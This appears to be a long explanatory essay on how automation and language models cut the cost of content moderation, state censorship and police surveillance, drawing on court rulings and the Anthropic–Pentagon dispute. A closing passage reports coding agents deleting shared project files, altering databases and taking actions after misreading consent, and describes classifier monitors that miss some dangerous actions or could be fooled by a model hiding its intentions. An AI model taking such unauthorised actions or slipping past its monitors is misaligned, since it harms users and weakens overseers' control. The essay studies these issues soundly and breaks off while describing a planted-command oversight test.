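Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that TikTok reported 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative for that half-year, while the EU's public database, which should match, had 169 million. The 7.1 million reversals would be 2.8% of 259 million actions, close to TikTok's figure of 2.4%. The headline figure of 112 million removals may therefore leave out most of the actions TikTok takes on posts and accounts.

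Trujillo and colleagues also identify the 97.6% as precision, the share of automated removals that were right. Harmful posts that the software left up don't affect precision, but they lower recall, the share of all rule-breaking content that the software catches. TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, but Facebook reported 52%, alongside a precision of 96%. By that measure, Facebook's software misses nearly half of the rule-breaking content, which users and reviewers then have to find.

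A company can make its error rate look lower by choosing a bigger denominator. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter. That content amounts to hundreds of billions of pieces, so the claim would be true even if Meta had wrongly removed 150 million of them.

Independent reviewers overturn platforms' decisions more often than the platforms reverse their own. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions for which it could examine the content, but there were fewer than 3,000 of these, and people probably brought the cases they felt surest about. It ruled against platforms in 63% of cases where they had left harmful content up and 52% of cases where they had removed something, so removing more would not fix the problem by itself. Maynard reports that outside bodies as a whole ruled against platforms 85.5% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret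 because Appeals Centre Europe decided over 7,000 cases in the user's favour only because the platform never sent the content.

All of these measures need someone to look at the posts again. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counting a system's actions can't reveal its mistakes, because the system treats all its decisions as right. Meta has begun to use AI to help estimate how much harmful content remains on its platforms. If the same kind of model both removes posts and measures what is left, it could miss the same things both times. A company that saves money on moderators should probably spend some of the savings on people who check random samples.

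### What automation improves

The most obvious gain from automation is speed. TikTok removed 96.3% of the content it took down for breaking its rules before any user reported it. Facebook's staff handle all reports of illegal content manually, and took a median of 9.2 hours to act on them. A video of an attack can reach a huge audience in that time. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), an analysis of decisions in the EU database, found that automation was strongly associated with faster moderation. Some of that association would exist however good the software was, because platforms automate the easy cases first.

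Software is also more consistent than a large workforce. Two reviewers can judge the same joke differently, and a tired reviewer can make a different decision than they did that morning. A matching system treats every copy of a picture alike, so it also repeats any mistake on every copy. A software error can therefore cause far more wrongful removals than one careless moderator could. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals.

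Moderators may gain the most from automation. Some spend their shifts looking at beheadings and child abuse, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Meta names repetitive reviews of graphic content as work its new systems can take over. A system could be worth using for these reviews even if it made slightly more mistakes than a person. Moderators who can move to other work would benefit, but the gain is less clear for contractors who lose their income.

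Speakers of small languages could benefit too. A language model that reads Latvian reasonably well can check posts at any hour, and Meta won't have to decide whether another Latvian-speaking reviewer is worth the cost. Platforms would still need a few people who know the language to test whether the model works.

EU law largely leaves platforms to decide what resources they devote to moderation. According to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, the Digital Services Act has no specific rules on this, though it does require platforms to involve qualified staff in handling complaints.

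### Censors who never run out of time

Governments that censor their citizens face the same shortage of people to read posts, and in their case the shortage might protect people. China's censorship system is the best studied. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts tracked posts on nearly 1,400 Chinese sites and reported in 2013 that the sites removed posts largely by hand, usually within a day. For a second study, they set up their own Chinese social media site and asked the software supplier how to satisfy the authorities. The supplier advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

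That is one censor for every 17,000 to 25,000 users, a higher ratio of staff to users than Meta's for German. Many sites also used software that held back posts containing certain keywords. But critics avoided the keywords with puns, and supporters of the government used the same words as its opponents, so people had to sort out the results.

King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors often left up harsh criticism of officials but removed posts that might bring people together in the street, even when the posts supported the government. They saw this as a deliberate policy, and on their reading, ten times as many censors would not have deleted much more criticism. But short-staffed censors would also start with the most dangerous posts, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether policy or a shortage of censors protected the critics.

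Language models weaken whatever protection a shortage of censors gave. If a censor earns $3 an hour and needs 20 seconds per post, reading a million posts costs about $17,000. If each post takes 500 tokens (fragments of words), including the model's instructions, a small language model priced at ten cents per million tokens could read them all for around $50. It can also recognise puns that a keyword filter would miss.

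A leaked dataset suggests that someone in China has been working on using a language model to flag sensitive posts. The journalist Charles Rollet reported in March 2025 that it contained 133,000 examples meant for this purpose, including complaints about rural poverty and about police who extort money from businesses. Another example used an old idiom, about monkeys scattering when their tree falls, that contains no forbidden word. The newest entries dated from December 2024. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it went into use.

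Much of this is the everyday criticism that King, Pan and Roberts found censors leaving up a decade earlier. The dataset may therefore point to wider censorship now that reading posts takes little human attention. It may also have been used to monitor public opinion, since flagged posts aren't necessarily deleted.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, concluded in December 2025 that AI already does much of the work of online censorship in China, but that the system still depends on human reviewers for political and cultural judgement. Meta divides the work in a similar way, but a censor can tolerate far more mistakes than Meta can. Deleting an innocent post does an authoritarian government very little harm, and the person who wrote it has no independent body to appeal to. States may therefore be able to dismiss their reviewers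 while the software still makes too many mistakes for a commercial platform.

Filters can suppress political speech even when nobody intends it. In May 2020 YouTube admitted that it had been automatically deleting comments that contained certain phrases critical of the Chinese Communist Party, and blamed an error in its enforcement systems.

Foreign platforms now also block content automatically for some governments. Authorities in the EU sent Facebook 1,965 orders against illegal content in the first half of 2025, and Meta says it checks each one against its own rules and then for legal validity. But it says the law in a few countries requires it to restrict content automatically and at scale. Facebook and Instagram restricted over 27 million items under local laws worldwide in the second half of 2025, a total driven by automated blocks in Indonesia. The figure covers every kind of illegal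 content, so it doesn't measure political censorship.

At 30 seconds per item, a full-time staff of about 250 could have reviewed those 27 million items. Meta could easily have paid for that. A government with less money, or one that wanted every post in the country read, could not have done the same with human reviewers.

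## Surveillance when watching was expensive

Unlike a censor, who already has the post he wants to delete, a police force that wants to know where someone goes must first collect the information and then have somebody look at it. For a long time one officer did both at once by following the suspect and watching what he did. Cameras, tracking devices and phone records separated the two jobs. They made collecting cheap decades before software could do much of the looking, so police forces built up far more recordings than their staff could watch.

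### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimates the cost of having US federal agents secretly track someone. The average FBI agent cost $130,962 a year in salary, benefits and extra pay for long hours. Agents worked an average of 50 hours a week, or 2,600 hours a year, so one agent's time cost about $50 an hour.

A target can easily spot or lose a lone agent, so covert teams surround the target to give someone a clear path whichever way the target turns. Bankston and Soltani assumed a team of five, costing $250 an hour on foot or $275 in cars. The car figure is a little low, because they assumed one agent in each of the five cars but two agents when a single car follows the target.

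In the 1980s police could hide a radio beeper in a car and follow its signal from two to four miles away, so one car with two agents was enough. With a GPS tracker, nobody has to follow the car. Two agents spend an hour installing the tracker and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service costs $40 a month. Bankston and Soltani based their figures for phone tracking on what phone companies charged police in 2009.

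| Method | Agents on duty during tracking | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | 1 | $50 | $50 |
| Covert team on foot | 5 | $250 | $250 |
| Covert team in cars | 5 | $275 | $275 |
| Beeper and one car | 2 | $113 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | 0 | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone, T-Mobile | 0 | $4.17 | $4.17 |
| Phone, AT&T | 0 | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone, Sprint | 0 | $1.25 | $0.04 |

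Wages account for nearly all of the difference. The beeper still required two agents for every hour of tracking, so it cut the cost by little more than half. Over 28 days, a covert team in cars costs $184,800 and a GPS tracker $240, a ratio of 770 to one. *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani's blog post about the research, puts GPS at only 28 times cheaper, apparently because it uses the figures for a single day.

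These figures all leave out the cost of reviewing what the devices collect. The comparison is therefore uneven, because agents in cars watch the suspect as they follow, while a tracker only records places and times. For a single suspect the omission hardly matters, since an analyst who spent an hour a day on the GPS record would raise the 28-day cost to $1,640, still less than a hundredth of the cost of the cars.

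The cost of looking at the data matters much more when police track many people. At Sprint's price, tracking a million phones for 28 days would cost $30 million. If agents spent five minutes a day on each person's movements, their time would cost another $117 million, and the work would take nearly 12,000 agents, close to the FBI's total number of special agents. Once location data became cheap to collect, the cost of looking at it was the main barrier to tracking a whole city instead of a few suspects.

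### Inside the camera room

Street cameras were an early test of how much watching a city would pay for. In 1995 and 1996, the sociologists Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong shadowed 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours in total. *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* calculates that a 20-camera system produces 43 million frames a day. That is 480 hours of video a day, which would fill 60 eight-hour shifts if each person watched one camera at a time.

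One town had over 100 cameras, but its main monitors usually showed only the 25 or so in the centre. Across all three control rooms, the researchers recorded 888 targeted surveillances, or about three every two hours. They counted a surveillance as targeted if an operator watched a person or group for more than a minute or responded to an outside request, such as a call from the police.

With so little time, operators had to decide quickly who looked suspicious. Men made up 93% of the main targets, teenagers 39% and black people 31%. Black people's share of targets was one and a half to two and a half times their share of the local population. Operators watched only a quarter of people because of their behaviour, and nearly a third only because they belonged to a particular social group. In one case, two operators spent six minutes waiting for four boys aged about 10 to 12 to run out of a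 toy shop with stolen goods. The boys walked out with nothing, but the operators kept following them, looking for bulges under their T-shirts.

The shortage of attention therefore protected some people much better than others. A middle-aged shopper could be almost certain that nobody was watching, but a black teenager in a baseball cap could not. Operators still have discretion over whom they watch. Piza and Moton (2023), in *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion*, found that organisational culture, operators' characteristics and surrounding land use may all affect their choices.

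Most cameras did not feed into a staffed room. Norris and McCahill (2006), in *CCTV*, surveyed shops and other premises on a busy street in south London. Of the 49 systems for which they had information on monitoring, someone watched 78% irregularly and only 10% all the time. They extrapolated from their surveys of the area to a tentative total of 4.2 million cameras in the UK. If the street was typical enough to support that total, it also implies that nobody was watching most of those cameras.

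### Two figures from a sales paper

*The Human Ceiling*, a paper by Russell published by the software company Ambient.ai, reports that one city's camera-to-operator ratio fell from 73:1 to 33:1 after its system outgrew its staff. It also refers to an evaluation in which operators averaged about one arrest per 967 hours of monitoring. The paper gives no direct source for either figure, and companies that sell video software have an interest in making human watchers look ineffective.

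The first ratio evidently comes from Newark, New Jersey. Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014) report in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* that two operators per shift monitored the city's 146 cameras, or 73 each. The lower ratio probably describes an experiment in which an extra operator watched selected cameras during certain shifts, rather than a lasting change in staffing.

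Newark's results were worse than the sales paper suggests. Weekly detections fell by 92% over the whole expansion, from 26.84 to 2.11. The 47% reduction in proactive surveillance that Russell cites is the upper estimate for each phase. Two operators were on duty at all hours, for a total of 336 working hours a week, so at the lower rate they reported an incident about once every 159 hours. Arrests and other police action followed about once every 275 hours.

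The number of detections fell when there were more cameras, perhaps because people see less when they have more screens. If attention were simply a fixed pool of hours, the number should have stayed the same. In a 1973 experiment that Russell describes, observers caught about 84% of staged incidents on nine screens but 64% on sixteen. Operators also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch.

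But Newark's operators gave another reason. Their reports joined the same queue as emergency calls, and cars often arrived too late to be useful. One operator did not report an incident because "by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone". Besides the shortage of watchers, a shortage of patrol cars or the rules for dispatching them also limited the system, and software that spotted every crime would have made the queue longer.

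The figure of 967 hours most likely comes from Jason Ditton and Emma Short's 1999 study of Glasgow's 32 street cameras, which Piza and colleagues cite on arrests. Since 967 hours is almost exactly 40 days, it looks like the time one camera ran for each arrest, rather than the time one operator worked. If so, the whole system led to an arrest about every 30 hours. That is still not many arrests, but it would mean the operators were far more productive than the sales paper implies.

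### A state that hired its watchers

East Germany took manual surveillance further than almost any other country. In October 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. Estimates of its unofficial informers range from about 170,000 to 190,000.

Even a staff of this size could not have followed many people. Keeping five agents on a target around the clock takes about 17 agents if each works 50 hours a week. If every Stasi employee had done nothing else, they could have followed about 5,400 people at once, or one East German in 3,000.

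Informers reduced the labour needed for surveillance, because a colleague or neighbour was already near the target and could collect information in hardly any extra time. Officers still had to recruit the informers, meet them and write up what they said, and the Stasi left behind about 111 kilometres of files. The cost of labour shaped the Stasi's methods, but it did not stop a determined dictatorship from assigning roughly 1% of the country's workforce to the work.

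This would be expensive for a larger and richer country too. At the Stasi's ratio of staff to population, the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time staff. Using Bankston and Soltani's figure for the cost of an average FBI agent, they would cost about $250 billion a year.

### Software that does the looking

Plate readers automate one of the simplest surveillance tasks. A roadside camera photographs each passing car, and software reads its number plate and compares it with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Flock Safety, a large American supplier, says its cameras make more than 20 billion reads a month. At two seconds each, checking them by hand would take about 70,000 full-time staff.

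The saved plate reads also make it easy to search past records. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that an officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Hardly any case, whatever the reason for the search, would have justified asking all the agencies that own those cameras to check their records by hand.

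A plate reader can read nearly every plate correctly and still produce many false alerts, because very few cars are on the police watchlist. In a trial in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, more than a third of the alerts were misreads. An officer who stops a car without checking the photograph against the watchlist may point a gun at innocent people.

The same arithmetic applies to face scanning. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras scanned over three million faces in the year to September 2025. The cameras produced about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false, and led to 962 arrests. The police give the error rate as 0.0003% of faces scanned. It was about 0.5% of alerts, which is still low and is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Officers had to look at only about one face in 1,500, so the software removed almost all of the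 watching, though each operation still needed officers on the street.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. Ten cases are too few to prove much, but larger tests of different software found a similar disparity. The UK's Home Office published those tests in December 2025, and police use the software to search their database of photographs. At one setting, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Police can choose a stricter setting, which narrows the gap but finds fewer genuine matches.

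Software is much less reliable when it has to interpret what people are doing. France allowed police and transport operators to test such software around the 2024 Paris Olympics. An official committee reported in early 2025 that it had raised 270 alerts about abandoned objects on the national railway. About 62% were false, and staff found only 21 worth acting on. The software may still save labour compared with having staff watch every platform, but it won't if someone has to go and check every alert.

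In October 2025 software at a high school near Baltimore mistook a 16-year-old student's bag of crisps for a gun. The school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it. The principal missed the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, who called for help, and armed police handcuffed the student. The security staff had caught the error, but too late to stop others from acting on the alert.

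Language models can automate the handling of material that older software could not easily process, such as a long conversation or a vague description. Flock now lets officers search for a vehicle by describing it in ordinary words. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas. The department has published no error rate for this work, and the rate is hard to judge because people disagree about what counts as support.

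A small language model that could read a million posts for a censor at a cost of about $50 could read private messages at the same price. If 340 million Americans each sent 50 messages a day, reading them all would cost $850,000 a day, or about $310 million a year. That is roughly one eight-hundredth of the cost of a staff on the Stasi's scale, and the Stasi read only a fraction of what people wrote.

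People would still have to check what the model found. If it flagged one message in 10,000, there would be 1.7 million flags a day, and spending one minute on each would take about 3,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Nearly all the flags would be false if the government were looking for something as rare as a terrorist plot. A government that only wanted to intimidate its critics could skip the check, just as a censor can.

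### What police gain

Police argue that cheaper surveillance can solve crimes that would otherwise go unsolved. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the investigation stalled after officers had interviewed witnesses and reviewed security footage. The robber seemed to be talking on a phone in the footage, so police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to disclose which phones were near a place at a given time.

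Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers narrowed these to nine and received two hours of each user's movements, then narrowed them to three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. With a location recorded every two minutes, the first two steps gave officers at most about 1,100 points, which one person could review in a day.

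Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. This growth suggests that police had long wanted to know who was near a crime scene but had no easy way to find out, although some of it must reflect officers learning that the method existed. The Court acknowledged that it is uncertain how often these warrants solve crimes.

An experiment in Newark also provides evidence that more watching can prevent crime. Piza and colleagues paired 38 camera areas by their level of calls to the police and randomly chose one of each pair for extra attention. During about 40 four-hour shifts, an additional operator watched the cameras in the chosen areas and could radio two patrol cars reserved for the purpose. Violent crime and social disorder fell significantly compared with the other areas, but drug crime hardly changed.

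The experiment added an operator and patrol cars at the same time, so it can't show how much the watching contributed. Research that Russell summarises suggests the watching helped, since actively monitored cameras reduced crime significantly while those that only recorded did not. If software can do most of that monitoring, many more towns could afford it. Victims of crime in poor areas, where local government has little money for camera staff, might gain the most.

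Searching location data for a suspect also exposes the movements of people who were near the crime. The area searched around the credit union included a church, and the second batch of data showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Google disclosed data on 19 people in the search for one robber, and at least some of the others were presumably included only because they had carried a phone nearby.

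### Alito's tiny constable

American courts have had to decide whether cheaper tracking needs new legal limits. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. Following a car on public roads did not count as a search, and in *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that following one with the help of a radio beeper did not count either.

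In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Court considered a GPS tracker that agents had kept on a suspect's car for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority's reasoning relied on agents having physically attached the device to the car, so it would not help someone whose phone gave away the same information.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, relied on cost instead. Before computers, Alito wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant monitoring would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing separately, agreed that long-term tracking invaded privacy, so five justices shared that view.

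This is very close to Surden's idea that high costs can protect people as a law would, though Surden mainly addressed legislators. In 2011, the legal scholar Orin Kerr described how judges deal with the same problem. Under his theory of "equilibrium adjustment", courts tighten the limits on police when technology gives police new powers and relax them when it gives criminals an advantage, to keep the balance between police and criminals roughly where it was.

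Neither theory specifies how large a change in cost should trigger a new limit, and Alito's opinion contained no figures. Bankston and Soltani proposed that using a new technique is a search if it costs at most a tenth as much as the previous one. Over 28 days, a beeper costs about two fifths as much as a covert team in cars, so using one is not a search under this rule. A GPS tracker costs about 1/295 as much as a beeper, so using one is a search. Both results match what the Court decided.

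It also avoids a weakness Kerr had found in Alito's approach. Judges were supposed to ask whether people would expect the tracking, but most people don't know how often police track anyone. A court can at least check wages and service fees.

The proposal has several problems. The first is that police efficiency is not unconstitutional, as the Court noted in *Knotts*. A fingerprint database also makes detectives many times more productive, and few people would want to ban it for that reason. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is desirable, but that a sudden large increase in police power needs legal limits to prevent abuse. They concede that a threshold of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

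The choice of baseline matters more. The rule compares each technique's cost with that of the previous generation, so two successive technologies that each cut costs fivefold would both pass, although together they would make tracking 25 times cheaper. Cost is also a poor guide to how much a technique reveals. A "Stingray", a device that imitates a phone mast, can collect the locations of nearby phones as well as the suspect's. The rule does not flag it when police use it outdoors, because two agents still have to drive it around at $105 an hour.

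AI exposes a larger gap in Bankston and Soltani's rule, which counts only the cost of acquiring information. If a language model made it a thousand times cheaper to examine records the police already have, the cost measured by the rule would not change. The omission was reasonable in 2014, when the largest savings were in collecting information. A 2026 version of the test would have to include the labour of reviewing it.

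### From Carpenter to Chatrie

Courts have adopted Alito's reasoning about cost but no numerical test. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. The Court repeated Alito's point that following someone for a long time had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", whereas police could consult location records at the click of a button.

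In *Carpenter*, the Court also recognised that police can look back at anyone's past movements when a company has already recorded everyone's. Surveillance used to require police to choose a suspect before they began, as an agent with a GPS tracker still must. With stored phone records, they can wait until they know what they are looking for, then search a period when they had no interest in the person.

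On 29 June 2026 the Court applied this reasoning to Chatrie's case and ruled that obtaining even two hours of phone location data from Google is a search. The vote was six to three, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling the Court's first digital surveillance decision since *Carpenter*.

The government had argued that two hours reveal too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan answered in the majority opinion that even a short visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally can reveal a lot, and that constitutional protection applies even before police have gone too far. When police can pick the most useful hours from a complete record, the time limit is "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". Picking those hours also saves police labour, since nobody has to read the rest.

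The Court moved away from a test based on cost and relied on how much phone records reveal and on the fact that they cover everyone. Two hours of surveillance by a covert team in cars would cost $550, which is no great obstacle for police investigating an armed robbery, so the government would have had a better argument if cost were all that mattered.

Alito dissented in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, although both majorities quoted his *Jones* opinion. The *Chatrie* dissent objected that the records covered a brief period in a public place and belonged to Google. Alito called *Carpenter* a stark departure from earlier law. One can accept that the high cost of surveillance once protected privacy and still think that legislators, rather than judges, should replace that protection.

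The ruling does not ban geofence warrants. The U.S. Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was specific enough and had sufficient grounds at each step. Chatrie's conviction may stand even if the warrant fell short, because officers relied on it in good faith. Google has meanwhile made these warrants much less useful. Since July 2025 it has stored location histories on users' devices, and it says it can no longer search them for the police.

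Plate readers and street cameras are a harder case. The majority stressed that phones follow people into homes and doctors' offices. A roadside camera records only what any passer-by could see, although no passer-by would remember every car for a month. A large enough network of cameras could record much of what the tracker in *Jones* did, without anyone touching the car.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

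In February 2026 a dispute broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic would not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes".

In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine these scattered details into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Where such surveillance was legal, he said, it was only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

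The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, and pointed out that it was illegal. He also said the military would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's technology programmes, argued that at some level people have to trust the military to do the right thing.

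When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in military work. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the appeals court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

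The Pentagon has a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a government that abuses surveillance but have no say over a software company, and a supplier with a veto might later use it for reasons few people share. But a company that sells a tool doesn't normally have to supply it for every legal use, and the government can buy from a competitor.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. If "mass surveillance" means intercepting Americans' communications without legal authority, Parnell was right that the law forbids it. Amodei's example was data the government could obtain legally, which few people had worried about while nobody had time to go through it. A report for the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, confirmed that US intelligence agencies buy large amounts of such data and warned that it can reveal intimate details about people. *Chatrie*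 does not settle whether agencies need a warrant to buy this data, because the police in that case compelled Google to hand data over, while a data broker sells it willingly.

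## Software agents and the approval prompt

Claude Code is a software agent, built on Anthropic's Claude models, that programmers use to write and change code. Suppose a programmer asks it to find out why a website keeps logging customers out. The agent searches the project for the login code, reads several files, edits one, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again. It repeats this cycle, sometimes dozens of times, until the tests pass or it stops without a fix.

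At each step the model writes a command and the program carries it out on the programmer's computer, so a mistake can do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted parts of a shared project, and another that tried to alter a live database. Because of this risk, Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file.

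### Waiting for a click

Answering a prompt takes a few seconds, so the decisions themselves take little time. Someone who gets 100 prompts in a day and spends eight seconds on each loses about 13 minutes. The larger problem is that the agent stops until someone answers, so the programmer has to stay near the screen.

If a programmer doing other work answers one waiting prompt every five minutes, the agent can run 12 commands an hour. A task with 100 prompts would take more than eight hours, even if the agent itself needed only ten minutes. Overnight, the agent would stop at the first prompt and wait until morning. Staying at the screen is no better. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), quotes a programmer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

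OpenAI's agent, Codex, needs fewer approval prompts because it works in a sandbox, an enclosed area where it can edit a project and run commands without asking. According to OpenAI's documentation, it has to ask before it leaves the sandbox, uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 would have interrupted a user. That is only about 7% of actions, but it still means an interruption about once every 14 actions.

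### What changed with experience

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reported how people's supervision of Claude Code changed as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

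Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. The interruptions suggest that at least some of them were still paying attention, though interruptions are a rough measure of supervision. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which need more help.

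The study also found that the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so most people used the agent much as before.

Anthropic released better models during those months, but the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each release. If only the models' ability had kept turns short, a better model should have lengthened them soon after it came out. A steady rise fits better with people gradually learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs. Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could already work more independently than users let them.

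From mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although the models had not got worse, which also suggests that turn length depends on more than the models' ability. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from their holidays may have switched from hobby projects to narrower work tasks.

Trust and habit may not fully explain the rise in automatic approval. People who disliked the agent presumably gave up before their 750th session, so some of the rise may reflect who stayed. Anthropic was also improving the product throughout. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users probably came to trust the agent more partly because it had become more capable.

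Figures from OpenAI show that its own users tend to run more agents at once than people outside the company. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted each person's concurrent Codex agents during a week in June. Among OpenAI's users, 28.6% had at least five running at some point, and 10.7% never ran more than one. Outside the company, about two thirds never ran more than one. At the 99th percentile of OpenAI staff, agents worked for a combined 71 hours a day, the equivalent of about three running around the clock.

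Johnston and colleagues argue that if only a model's ability mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. But OpenAI's staff also know the tools unusually well and can use them without limit at little cost, so skill and money may explain some of the gap in use, along with trust.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people are asked for approval so often that they start giving it by reflex. According to Anthropic, the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which is enough time for this habit to form. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

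If nearly all commands are harmless, even a perfectly careful user will approve nearly all of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people had stopped reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because people can reject a safe plan when they would do the job differently. But it does show that users will read and argue when a request is in plain language and concerns something they have an opinion about.

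The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run any Python program.

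Prompts can fail even when people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agent incidents, found 80 cases in which the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped much in these cases unless the user had opened the script.

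Of the 107 programmers whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also considers this approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

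### Letting a second model answer

Both Anthropic and OpenAI responded by having another model answer most of the prompts. In Claude Code's "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit the project without any check, since programmers can review and undo the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong one can't affect the decision.

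The classifier first makes a quick pass to flag anything doubtful, then a slower pass to reason about what it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

In early tests, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed about nine (17%) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted inside Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, an instruction to "clean up" some changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

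OpenAI's version reviews only what leaves the sandbox. Of the 720 requests in the snapshot, it approved 713 and rejected seven. The agent found another way forward in four of those seven cases, so only three reached the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that stops fell about 200-fold overall. They caution that the reviewer can't guarantee security and might approve a harmless-looking request from a model hiding its intentions.

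### The planted command

Whether replacing people in this way makes agents more dangerous depends on how well people were checking. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if they approved it.

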